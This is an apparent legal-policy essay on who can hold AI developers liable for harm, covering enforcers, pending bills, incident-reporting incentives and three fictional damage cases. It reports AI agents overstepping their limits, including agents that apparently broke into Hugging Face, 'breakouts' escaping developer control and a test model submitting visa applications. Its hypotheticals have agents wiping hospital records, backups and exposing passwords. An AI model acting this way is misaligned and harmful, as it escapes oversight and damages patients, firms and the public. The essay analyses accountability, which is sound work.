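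The courts decided what the government may do to a company that refuses its demands. Neither considered what Anthropic owed to the people whom an autonomous weapon might kill or an agency might watch. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, no member of the public could have used either statute to undo the agreement. The First Amendment, on which Lin relied, would equally protect a developer that campaigned for autonomous weapons.

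The two restrictions also belonged to Anthropic, as terms between the company and its customers, and it could have traded them away as it did most of the others. If the department had broken the surveillance rule, Anthropic might have been able to sue for breach of contract. The people under surveillance, like the cyclist, probably couldn't have sued, because they were not parties to the contract. They might have a constitutional claim against the government, but the state secrets privilege could defeat it.

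The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 could also affect safeguards that do protect strangers. According to a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq, ordinary training and safety guardrails can count as manipulation if they risk disrupting what the government wants to do. Suppose the developer in the hospital attack closes the loophole by training its model to refuse to write working attack code, however users describe themselves, and a military cyber unit wants that code. If the developer won't supply a version without the fix, the department could arguably exclude it as a supply chain risk. The developer can avoid this by building a separate version for the military, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leaving the fix in the version that criminals can reach, though a small developer may not be able to afford two models.

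A third party who wanted to force a developer to refuse a government demand would need a law that restricts the use itself, such as a statute forbidding the sale of models for weapons that fire without a human decision. Neither court had such a law to apply.

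## Who can enforce the duty, and what they have done so far

The developer in the cyclist's case owes her reasonable care, but that duty has little practical effect unless she, an official, an investor or an insurer acts on a breach. If the government has made a security claim, it also matters whether the president's administration can stop any of them from acting.

| Enforcer | What it can obtain | Can the US executive stop it? |
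|---|---|---|
| Injured people | Damages, sometimes a court order | Only with a security instrument, such as a secrecy claim |
| State attorneys general | Fines, court orders, conditions on how a company governs itself | Not directly; it can challenge the state law in court or ask Congress to displace it |
| Federal Trade Commission | Orders against unfair or deceptive conduct, and fines for breaking them | In practice, yes |
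| Justice Department | Criminal charges and civil suits | Yes |
| European Commission | Documents, tests of the model, fines, removal from the EU market | No, though it can retaliate |
| Other governments | Whatever their own law allows | No, though it can retaliate |
| Shareholders | Changes in oversight, and money that usually goes to the company | No |
| Insurers | Higher premiums, safety conditions, refusal of cover | No, though a government promise to pay weakens their influence |

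### Injured people

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict against a frontier developer over a physical injury. Character.AI's makers settled with Megan Garcia, and most of the suits against OpenAI had not reached trial.

Cost stops many claims before secrecy or preemption can matter. American injury lawyers usually take a third of what they win and nothing if they lose. If the cyclist's broken leg is worth $150,000 and she has a 40% chance of winning, her lawyer's expected fee is $20,000, which may not cover the cost of one expert on language models. The cases that reach court therefore tend to involve deaths or large groups of plaintiffs.

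Injured people also need to know that a model was involved. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration's confidential framework for advanced models has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that occur before a model's release. The Hugging Face breach was such an incident.

### State attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue without an injured client or a share of the damages. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and Kentucky's attorney general used that state's law in January 2026 to sue Character.AI over harm to children.

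The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the most unusual power. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, has its headquarters in California, and is controlled by a charity, so it could restructure in October 2025 only if neither attorney general objected. One of Delaware's conditions was that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. Federal officials can't waive that condition, even if they want a faster release.

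The states have been slower to use their new AI laws. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the allegation. As of early December, California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a case under the law.

Some attorneys general also work with the companies. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General And Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) describes a group that the attorneys general of Utah, a Republican, and North Carolina, a Democrat, founded with OpenAI and Microsoft. Officials can learn a lot from this work, but they may find it harder to sue their partners.

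California may soon gain a stronger power, to order the immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published expert recommendations that the state have this power, set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says that he had already signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verifiers and the other a register of AI auditors. The shutdown power would need legislation, and federal law would probably preempt it for a model that the Department of War was using in an operation.

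### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The harm from the attack on 30 hospitals fits this test well, since the patients had no way to avoid it. An American lead over China is hard to count as an offsetting benefit, because it is neither an ordinary consumer benefit nor a benefit to competition in a market.

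The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. Injured people can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

On 30 September 2026 a commission official confirmed to Reuters an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier. By early December, no case against a developer over the summer's breakouts had become public.

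The president has considerable influence over whether the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. That December, citing the president's AI Action Plan, the commission cancelled its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An agency head can investigate companies while advising the president on their industry, but the investigation can't be expected to be independent of the advice.

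### Whether a broken pledge is a deceptive practice

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September does not bind its signatories because no statute or contract backs it. A contract normally needs definite terms, and each side must give something in exchange for the other's promise. The companies promised to run controls and hire auditors, but there is no sign that the government promised anything enforceable in return. The accord also sets no penalty and gives members of the public no right to complain if a company breaks its word.

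The companies also control the standards they would be judged by. At a meeting on 3 December, they committed to adopting minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. By the end of 2026 they were to announce a process for checking that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This process directly addresses the July breach, but a company could set itself a low standard and meet it.

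A broken pledge can be deceptive even if it was voluntary. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The commission has applied this policy to voluntary schemes, bringing dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in transatlantic privacy programmes.

The result would depend on what the company told its customers. The case is strong if a developer's sales brochure tells hospitals that an outside auditor monitors its models under the accord, but the developer has never hired one, because hospitals care about that when they choose a supplier. The case is weak if the developer said only that it "will aim" to convene a board committee by a certain date and then misses it. A company that signs in good faith, changes its mind and says so publicly probably hasn't deceived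 anyone.

State officials could bring the same case if Ferguson declined to, and customers could too in some states. In 2002 California's supreme court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Californian voters have since limited such suits to people who lost money or property. A hospital that paid extra for an audited model might qualify, but the cyclist probably would not, because he or she bought nothing.

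### The Justice Department

The Justice Department can prosecute and sue companies, and the president can direct its priorities. Eastland reports that Trump has said the department should intervene if models get out of hand. Eastland also reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to a developer whose AI agents carry out an attack. Its offences generally require someone to intentionally access a computer without permission or knowingly transmit harmful code. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to. Prosecutors can't simply attribute an agent's aims to the company, as they might an employee's, because an agent isn't a legal person.

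The department's priorities mostly lie elsewhere. The memorandum of 13 October that created its task force, announced on 5 November, focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It also covers protecting American leadership in AI from "compromise". A developer fits these priorities more naturally as a potential victim of theft than as a source of danger, although "other unlawful conduct" could include its own. National Law Review notes that the memorandum doesn't expressly require the task force's approval for a case, but that the notification process tends to slow investigations and gives defence lawyers another office to lobby. By early December the department had apparently brought no charges against a frontier developer.

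### The administration's changing position in 2026

In March the White House's legislative framework recommended that states should not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully, as Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. If Congress had adopted that recommendation, the stroke patient could have lost her state claim, because the hospital gang was a third party breaking the law.

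After the summer's breakouts, the administration adopted the view of Treasury Secretary Bessent and Sacks that the government should rely on liability instead of new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt American law covers agents that act on their own. The administration's two positions are consistent if a developer is liable for what its model does unprompted but not for what a criminal makes it do. No official appears to have made that distinction clearly.

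The Super Intelligence Force issued its first warning on 9 October, after news broke that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. It told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, and said it would not tolerate delay. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the force threatened only unspecified consequences, and no federal statute generally requires AI developers to report their models' misbehaviour.

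At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability", and discussed no new rules. Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, took charge of building the system through which companies, including Anthropic, would report incidents.

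On 12 November the force changed its approach, according to an unnamed administration official cited in a Bloomberg report that Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays in Arabic. The force's members urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. They thought the standards agencies had used in past enforcement might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information.

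Other accounts describe a different beneficiary of the liability relief. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the task force wanted regulators to spare companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. In the hospital attack, that would help the hospitals, not the developer. The official statement, reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, distinguishes AI developers from operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms. Michael described progress on standards for developers to report safety incidents, and the members discussed letting operators come forward without fear of legal consequences.

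The case for relief is much better for the hospitals than for the developer, which made the agent. A hospital with reasonable security in 2025 may be helpless against an agent released in 2026, and punishing it would make no patient safer. Anyone who relies on the November recommendation needs the wording that the relevant agency adopted, because the force's recommendation doesn't itself grant immunity. The recommendation also can't cancel the stroke patient's lawsuit, since agencies control only their own enforcement.

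The October warning and the November recommendation could be consistent if agencies punished companies that hid incidents but not those that reported them promptly. The administration had not announced any mandatory reporting by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026), so a developer that stayed silent still faced little more than the force's disapproval.

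### The European Commission and other governments

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. The US government can't overrule the Commission, but it can put pressure on it. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

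No fine under the model rules appears to have followed by early December 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) questions whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act, and talks to Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for liability rules. She also asks who should answer for harm during testing. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. If a company's test agents attacked a European firm, the company could argue that it had intended a sealed test, and the Commission could answer that the conditions had become real.

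National governments have sometimes acted quickly under older laws. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after making changes. Canada had fewer laws it could use and relied on political pressure. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, ministers summoned OpenAI to explain why it hadn't reported the suspect's account, and the company promised to refer more cases to the police. That promise may save lives, but it gives victims no legal claim.

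Britain has a respected testing institute but few powers over the companies whose models it tests. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British protection. They include the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to obtain access to models or stop a dangerous one, as well as problems with liability and redress. The committee's members come from three parties, but it can only make recommendations to the government.

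### Shareholders

Directors of a Delaware company can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee its most serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board that never received reports about its models' escapes would face a similar complaint.

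The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to the people it hurt. The race argument also protects directors better than it protects the company in the cyclist's case. Delaware judges rarely second-guess a lawful business risk that directors considered honestly, such as releasing early to stay ahead of a rival.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public interest. Members of the public can't enforce that duty, but shareholders can if they hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is publicly listed. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion. No shareholder appears to have won a judgment over a frontier developer's safety failures.

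### Insurers

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to demand precautions, and can do so before anyone is hurt. So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

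The executive's statements can affect whether an insurance policy pays, although it can't order an insurer to cover a developer. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain severe state-backed attacks. Under some of the model wording, a government's attribution of an attack is the main evidence that a state backed it. If officials announced that a hostile state had directed the hospital gang, the hospitals' insurers might refuse to pay. The stroke patient's claim against the developer would survive, but the defendants could lose one of their sources of money.

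### Bills before Congress

| Proposal | Who may sue | What triggers it | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | US and state attorneys general, to stop hacking; developers and operators would also face civil and criminal liability | An operator knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, or a developer with reason to know of its hacking ability omits reasonable safeguards | No new exemption reported; the hacking statute it extends already exempts authorised intelligence and police work |
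| Anthropic's proposal | The Commerce Department only | An imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of 50 people killed or seriously injured | No exemption reported; the executive decides whether to go to court |
| House Democratic draft | Injured people, with an easier route to damages | Harm from an AI system | Nothing reported |
| Senate Democratic framework | No right to sue reported | "Catastrophic" risks | Nothing reported |

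Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced their bill in early October. Under it, a developer could be liable for leaving out safeguards even if it never wanted an attack, which addresses the problem of intent that limits the Justice Department. State attorneys general could act when federal officials would not. According to MeriTalk, Murphy said the bill would make company heads develop responsibly "or face prison time".

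The bill's usefulness to victims may depend on one sentence in the existing hacking statute. The statute lets injured people sue, but that sentence rules out claims over the negligent design of software. A developer that omitted reasonable safeguards would certainly argue that the omission was negligent design. Unless the final text removes the sentence or creates a separate claim, the attorneys general could gain a remedy that Hugging Face lacks. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the cyclist.

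Anthropic's proposal, which Politico reported in October, would let the government block a model's release or operation only over dangers from a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would judge whether the danger met the threshold, and a federal court in Washington, D.C., would decide. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the developers might pay the evaluators' salaries. Its headline overstates the threshold, since serious injuries count as well as deaths. Anthropic replied that the bill contains sensible policies it had advocated since June.

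A high threshold is defensible for a power to switch off a product that millions of people use, but letting only the Commerce Department file is harder to defend. An administration that thought a model essential to the race with China could decline to file, and no state, victim or other agency could file instead. The proposal would need no national security exemption, because the official who would claim it is the only one who can go to court. Allowing a state attorney general to file when the evaluators find that a model meets the threshold would solve most of this problem.

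The two Democratic plans appeared on 7 October. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers for damages, and a framework on catastrophic risks from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The House draft is the only one of the four proposals focused on people like the cyclist. Another bill, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their models and suspend users' access (Faegre Drinker, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December, so their sponsors, like those of the FRONTIER Act, would have to start again in January.

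### Trading liability for information

CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed the summer's breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. This is a problem for officials because an agency that learns of a breakout early can warn other companies. Companies that fear punishment have an obvious reason to keep quiet.

There is less evidence that fear of liability caused these delays. OpenAI didn't know its own agents were connected to an attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even with immunity, a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Better monitoring can help it notice, and the prospect of liability is one reason to pay for that monitoring.

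Suppose a developer discovers that its agents broke into a hospital supplier. If the facts become known, it expects to pay $10 million to regulators and $40 million to victims. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that they become known anyway. The expected cost of silence is therefore 30% of $50 million, or $15 million, while a public report costs $50 million.

The relief that agencies can offer removes the $10 million, but a public report would still cost the company $40 million, so it would still keep quiet. The offer works only if the report stays confidential and victims are no likelier to find out than before. The expected cost of reporting is then 30% of $40 million, or $12 million, which is less than the expected cost of silence.

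Congress could instead raise the penalty for hiding an incident. For the company to prefer a public report with no relief, the extra penalty would have to be about $117 million, since 30% of $167 million is $50 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that. The sums change with the assumptions, especially the 30%, and a company that cares about its reputation or its conscience may report even when hiding the incident would be cheaper. But the example shows why asking agencies to be lenient may achieve little without secrecy or a serious penalty for concealment.

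Existing schemes offer legal protection in return for safety reports in different ways. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the flying rules to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. A 2005 patient safety law is harsher on victims, because it generally prevents patients from obtaining the reports that hospitals prepare for special safety organisations. Patients can still use their medical records, but someone injured by an AI model may have no equivalent record of their own.

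The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share technical information about threats. It bars lawsuits over the sharing itself, exempts the information from public records requests and generally stops regulators from using it to punish the company. It doesn't protect a company from liability for carelessness that led to an attack. Constantin (2026) warns in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that without the act, "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". Congress extended the act in September 2026, but only until early December, so a company should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

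The pilots' scheme is the better model for AI developers. Agencies could waive their own penalties for a company that reports within a few days, fixes the fault and preserves the logs. They could refuse the waiver if anyone was hurt or the company hid what it knew. The company should also have to tell the people affected, as every state already requires after a breach of personal data. Technical details that would help attackers can stay confidential until the flaw is fixed. To bring her claim, the stroke patient needs to know which model wrote the attack code and when its developer learned of the fault, but she doesn't need the code itself.

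## Three cases worked through

The three cases are fictional, as are all their figures except those credited to a source. The numbers are round so that the arithmetic is easy to check, but in a real case lawyers would dispute them. Each case follows the same four steps: identifying the duty, identifying the security instrument, deciding whether that instrument defeats the duty, and finding who can enforce what remains.

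### Case one: an agent disables a hospital network

A developer sells an agent that maintains computer systems. A company that runs the records software for 1,000 hospitals uses it to install updates. One night an update fails, and the agent tries to fix the problem by wiping the servers that hold patients' records, and then the backups. For three weeks hospitals turn ambulances away and cancel operations, and some patients die. The deaths, injuries, repairs and lost income come to $20 billion. By comparison, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI laboratories had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage.

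Before the release, the developer's engineers proposed making the agent wait for a person's approval before deleting anything it couldn't restore. This safeguard would have cost $40 million, mostly in lost sales to customers who wanted the agent to work unattended. The engineers put the chance of an accident on this scale at 0.5% over the model's time on the market. Managers left the safeguard out. After the accident, ministers tell reporters that leadership in AI comes first.

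The developer owed the patients and the hospitals reasonable care. Under the Hand formula, the expected loss was

0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million

so the developer saved $40 million by leaving other people exposed to $100 million in expected harm. Omitting the safeguard was a breach.

That conclusion depends on three estimates. If the other two are right, omitting the safeguard is still a breach as long as the chance of an accident was above 0.2%, or the loss was above $8 billion, or the safeguard would have prevented more than 40% of such accidents. Smaller errors in two of the estimates can together reverse the conclusion. If the chance was 0.3% and the safeguard would have stopped only 60% of accidents, it would have prevented $36 million in expected harm, which is less than it cost.

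The second step is quick because the ministers have issued no order, signed no contract and passed no law. In the Iowa Covid-19 case, Tyson Foods failed to persuade the court that official encouragement amounted to government direction. It failed again in the Fifth Circuit's *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), which concerned two Texas plants and was also a dispute about which court should hear the claims. There it also cited conference calls with the White House and a tweet in which President Trump said he hadn't needed the Defense Production Act "because no one has said NO!" A minister's remark to reporters is weaker evidence of government direction than those calls and that tweet.

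With no instrument, the third step leaves both the moral and the legal duty in place. If the safeguard would have delayed the release, the developer could still use the ministers' argument by adding the country's cost of waiting to the $40 million in the formula. To escape a finding of negligence, it would have to show that the delay would have cost the country more than $60 million. A speech about leadership is not evidence of such a cost. If the developer produced good evidence, the hospitals could lose in negligence, but Walzer's argument for compensating people who bear the cost of a national benefit would still apply to them.

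At the fourth step, the patients, their families and state attorneys general can sue. No secrecy claim can block these suits, because the logs belong to a software company and the engineers' proposal is an ordinary business record. The hospitals will find it harder to recover income lost from cancelled operations, because the economic loss rule may exclude it unless their contracts cover it. The developer may also blame the software company for giving an agent access to the backups, and a jury could divide liability between them. But the claim is strong, and the main worry is whether anyone can pay $20 billion.

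### Case two: the same model flags civilians

The US Department of War buys the general-purpose model behind the agent, unmodified, under an "any lawful use" clause. It uses the model to search drone video abroad for vehicles carrying enemy fighters. In one month the model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 carry fighters. It classifies 95% of each kind correctly, so it flags 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. About five in six flags are therefore wrong. Officers approve a strike on one of the wrongly flagged vehicles, a van full of market traders, and the survivors sue the developer in an American court.

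Something similar appears to have happened in Syria in 2019. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Project Maven software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed near the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three farm workers in the vehicle died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

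The survivors' case begins with the developer's duty to take reasonable care over a known fault. In this example, its testers had noticed that the model often mistakes a loaded roof rack for a mounted gun, and the developer didn't pass this on. The survivors may have to rely on their own country's law. In *Hencely*, Justice Alito thought the possibility of applying Afghan law was a reason to keep such cases out of American courts, but the Supreme Court majority replied that American judges have long decided cases under foreign law.

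The only instrument so far is the contract, and the developer will rely on it to raise the government contractor defence.

1. Did the government approve reasonably precise specifications? No, because the department bought a stock product, and the contract has no terms on how the model should tell a trader from a fighter. One failure defeats the defence.
2. Did the model conform? There was nothing for it to conform to. If the contract had required 95% accuracy, the model would have met it, and the developer's position would be better.
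3. Did the developer pass on the dangers it knew about and the government didn't? The developer has a good answer on the number of false flags, because the department could do that sum itself and knew better than anyone how few vehicles carried fighters. It has no answer on the roof racks.

The department may also know Maven's general error rate. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the Pentagon's own data show that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. If the department had that figure, it can't say that mistakes surprised it. But an officer couldn't learn from a general error rate that a van with luggage on top needs a second look.

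The developer next argues that the decision to fire belonged to the military and that courts can't second-guess it under state law. *Hencely* leaves room for that argument, so the survivors should base their claims only on the roof-rack fault and the developer's silence. They then have to prove that the fault led to the strike, which means showing what the officers saw, whether they relied on it, and whether a warning would have changed their minds.

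It can be hard to find out what role an AI system played. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Many people blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts and outdated target lists. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked the target and whether a person had checked it. In late March, Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. A foreign trader's lawyer will find it even harder than members of Congress to get an answer.

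In the survivors' case, the government will probably assert the state secrets privilege over the drone video and the logs. As with the radar model, testing the civilian version, this time on photographs of the van, could prove the fault but not that an officer relied on the system that day. The judge might also dismiss the case if the developer's best defence, that the officers had other reasons to fire, depends on the same secret records.

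Rough odds show which obstacle matters most. Suppose the survivors' lawyer estimates these chances, each assuming success at the previous stage:

- 70% that the court finds a duty to foreign civilians and a breach of it;
- 70% that the survivors defeat the contractor defence and the argument about military decisions;
- 20% that enough evidence survives the secrecy claim;
- 50% that this evidence then proves the fault caused the strike.

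Multiplying these probabilities gives the survivors about a 5% chance of winning. Without the contractor defence and the argument about military decisions, their chance would be 7%. Without the government's secrecy claim, it would be almost 25%. So the survivors' claim most likely fails at the fourth step, for lack of evidence, even though the developer breached its duty and had no valid defence.

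Other routes might still help the survivors. An inspector general or a congressional committee could see the video, and the military can compensate victims directly if it chooses. Barakat filed a claim with the military, which rejected it. Shabibi reports that after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

### Case three: an order to remove the safeguard

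In this version, the developer did build the approval step. In June, during a wave of cyberattacks, the government orders the developer under the Defense Production Act to deliver the agent without it within ten days, because military defenders can't wait for a person to approve every deletion. The department runs the agent on a network it shares with private freight companies.

The agent does $200 million of damage to those companies. It wipes $120 million worth of shipping records while chasing malware. It writes passwords into a file that outsiders can read, and thieves use them to steal $50 million. It also deletes backups that cost $30 million to rebuild, because it misreads the dates on old files. The developer's testers had reported the password and date faults in March.

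The duty in this case is the same as before, and the order is a genuine security measure. Two questions separate the harm the order caused from the harm the developer caused. Would the loss have happened if the developer had delivered the same model with the approval step? Would it have happened if the developer had already fixed the faults it knew about and then obeyed the order in full?

| Loss | Approval step kept | Known faults fixed, order obeyed | Cause |
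|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping records, $120 million | Avoided | Happens anyway | The order |
| Stolen passwords, $50 million | Happens anyway | Avoided | The developer's earlier choice |
| Deleted backups, $30 million | Avoided | Avoided | Both |

The developer's defence is strongest on the shipping records, but section 707 alone may not be enough. In the Iowa case against Tyson, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellees* (2021) pointed out that a federal appeals court had adopted the narrow reading in 1995. On that reading, the section wouldn't block the freight companies' claim, because they aren't customers whose orders the government displaced.

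The developer would then turn to the defences for contractors. *Defending the Producers* (2020), published in a journal for defence lawyers, argues that *Yearsley* and the government contractor defence should shield companies from product liability claims over compelled production if they meet certain conditions. The order required the developer to omit the approval step, so the developer has a good argument on that feature if it told the department what the step was meant to prevent. One email saying "without approval, expect the agent to delete live records" could be worth $120 million to it. The freight companies would still have lost their records for the country's benefit, and on Walzer's view the government owes them something even if no court can order it to pay.

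The order itself may be invalid. The U.S. Department of Justice described the Act's powers in 2021 as "significant" but also "specific", and gave priority contracts, loans and loan guarantees as examples. Telling a company to supply the government first is a familiar use of the Act, but telling it to remove a safety feature is not. Without a law like section 707, a person who obeyed an invalid order could be liable for damages. *Hencely* cites the case of a naval captain named Little, who seized a Danish ship on the instructions of the secretary of the navy. In 1804 the Supreme Court made him pay damages because the instructions went beyond what Congress had allowed.

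The order does not excuse the developer for the stolen passwords. The fault existed in March, the approval step covered only deletions, and nobody in government asked for the passwords to be readable. Like the order that Tyson cited in Iowa, this one came too late to explain the harm.

The deleted backups are the hard part. The developer will say that the loss resulted at least indirectly from compliance, since a person would probably have refused to delete them, and that fixing the fault took three weeks when the order allowed ten days. The freight companies will answer that the developer had known about the fault since March. They have the better argument, because the developer could have fixed the fault and still obeyed the order, much as the maker of the air conditioner in *Boyle* could supply both the cooling and the safety feature. If the testers had found the fault two days before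 the order arrived, the developer's argument would be much stronger.

Hercules, one of the manufacturers of Agent Orange, shows that a company under government orders can still improve its product. Hercules said it made the herbicide under the Defense Production Act, and it followed a formula the military supplied. According to the 1994 appeals court opinion published by Justia, it learned in 1965 about the health risks of one ingredient and changed its production method to eliminate the dioxin. From 1966 to 1970 its product was not measurably contaminated. An AI developer that says an order left it no choice should be able to show that it looked for similar improvements.

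At the fourth step, the freight companies can sue over the $50 million and probably the $30 million. Their evidence about the passwords is in the developer's test reports from March, so a secrecy claim over the military network would weaken their suit less than in case two.

### Case one again, with damages capped

Suppose now that Congress had decided, before the hospital accident, to cap a developer's liability at the $500 million of insurance it must carry. The same sums apply without any statute if the developer has only $500 million to lose. If it leaves the safeguard out, its expected payout is

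0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million

The safeguard still costs $40 million and the public's expected loss is still $100 million, of which victims would bear $97.5 million. A manager who looked only at the money would leave the safeguard out and save $37.5 million, even though a court would call the omission negligent.

The incentive to adopt the safeguard returns when the chance of an accident multiplied by the cap exceeds the safeguard's cost. This table gives the expected payout, in millions of dollars, for a developer that omits it. Adopting the safeguard saves the developer money where the figure is above 40.

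| Chance of the accident | Cap of $500 million | Cap of $4 billion | Cap of $8 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 1% | 5 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 2% | 10 | 80 | 160 | 400 |
| 8% | 40 | 320 | 640 | 1,600 |

At the original 0.5% chance of an accident, the cap would have to rise sixteenfold, to $8 billion, before the developer's expected liability matched what it saves by omitting the safeguard. If the cap stayed at $500 million, the chance of an accident would have to rise to 8%. Between 0.2%, where omitting the safeguard becomes negligent, and 8%, the developer profits from its negligence.

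The type of liability also matters. Suppose the safeguard only cuts the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.1%. It then prevents $80 million in expected harm, so leaving it out is still a breach. Under negligence, a cap of $8 billion still restores the developer's incentive to install it. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for the accidents that the safeguard doesn't prevent. Installing it then reduces expected liability by only 0.4% of the cap, so the cap would have to reach $10 billion.

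A cap also affects a developer's incentives differently from a chance that victims' claims will fail. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan make this argument about caps and proportional reductions in liability generally in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. If there were no cap, but victims recovered only 2.5% of their losses because most never learned that a model was involved, the expected payout would again be $2.5 million. A developer that found a way to halve an accident's damage would then save $1.25 million. With the $500 million cap it would save nothing, because a $10 billion accident costs it as much as a $20 billion one.

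Compulsory insurance can help, but not at this level of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a company without the assets to pay for an accident has little reason to insure against it voluntarily. If the law requires cover, the company pays for the expected loss in advance through its premium. But an insurer that owes at most $500 million would charge around $2.5 million plus its costs, so it could offer a discount of only about $2.5 million for installing the safeguard. With $8 billion of cover, the discount could reach $40 million.

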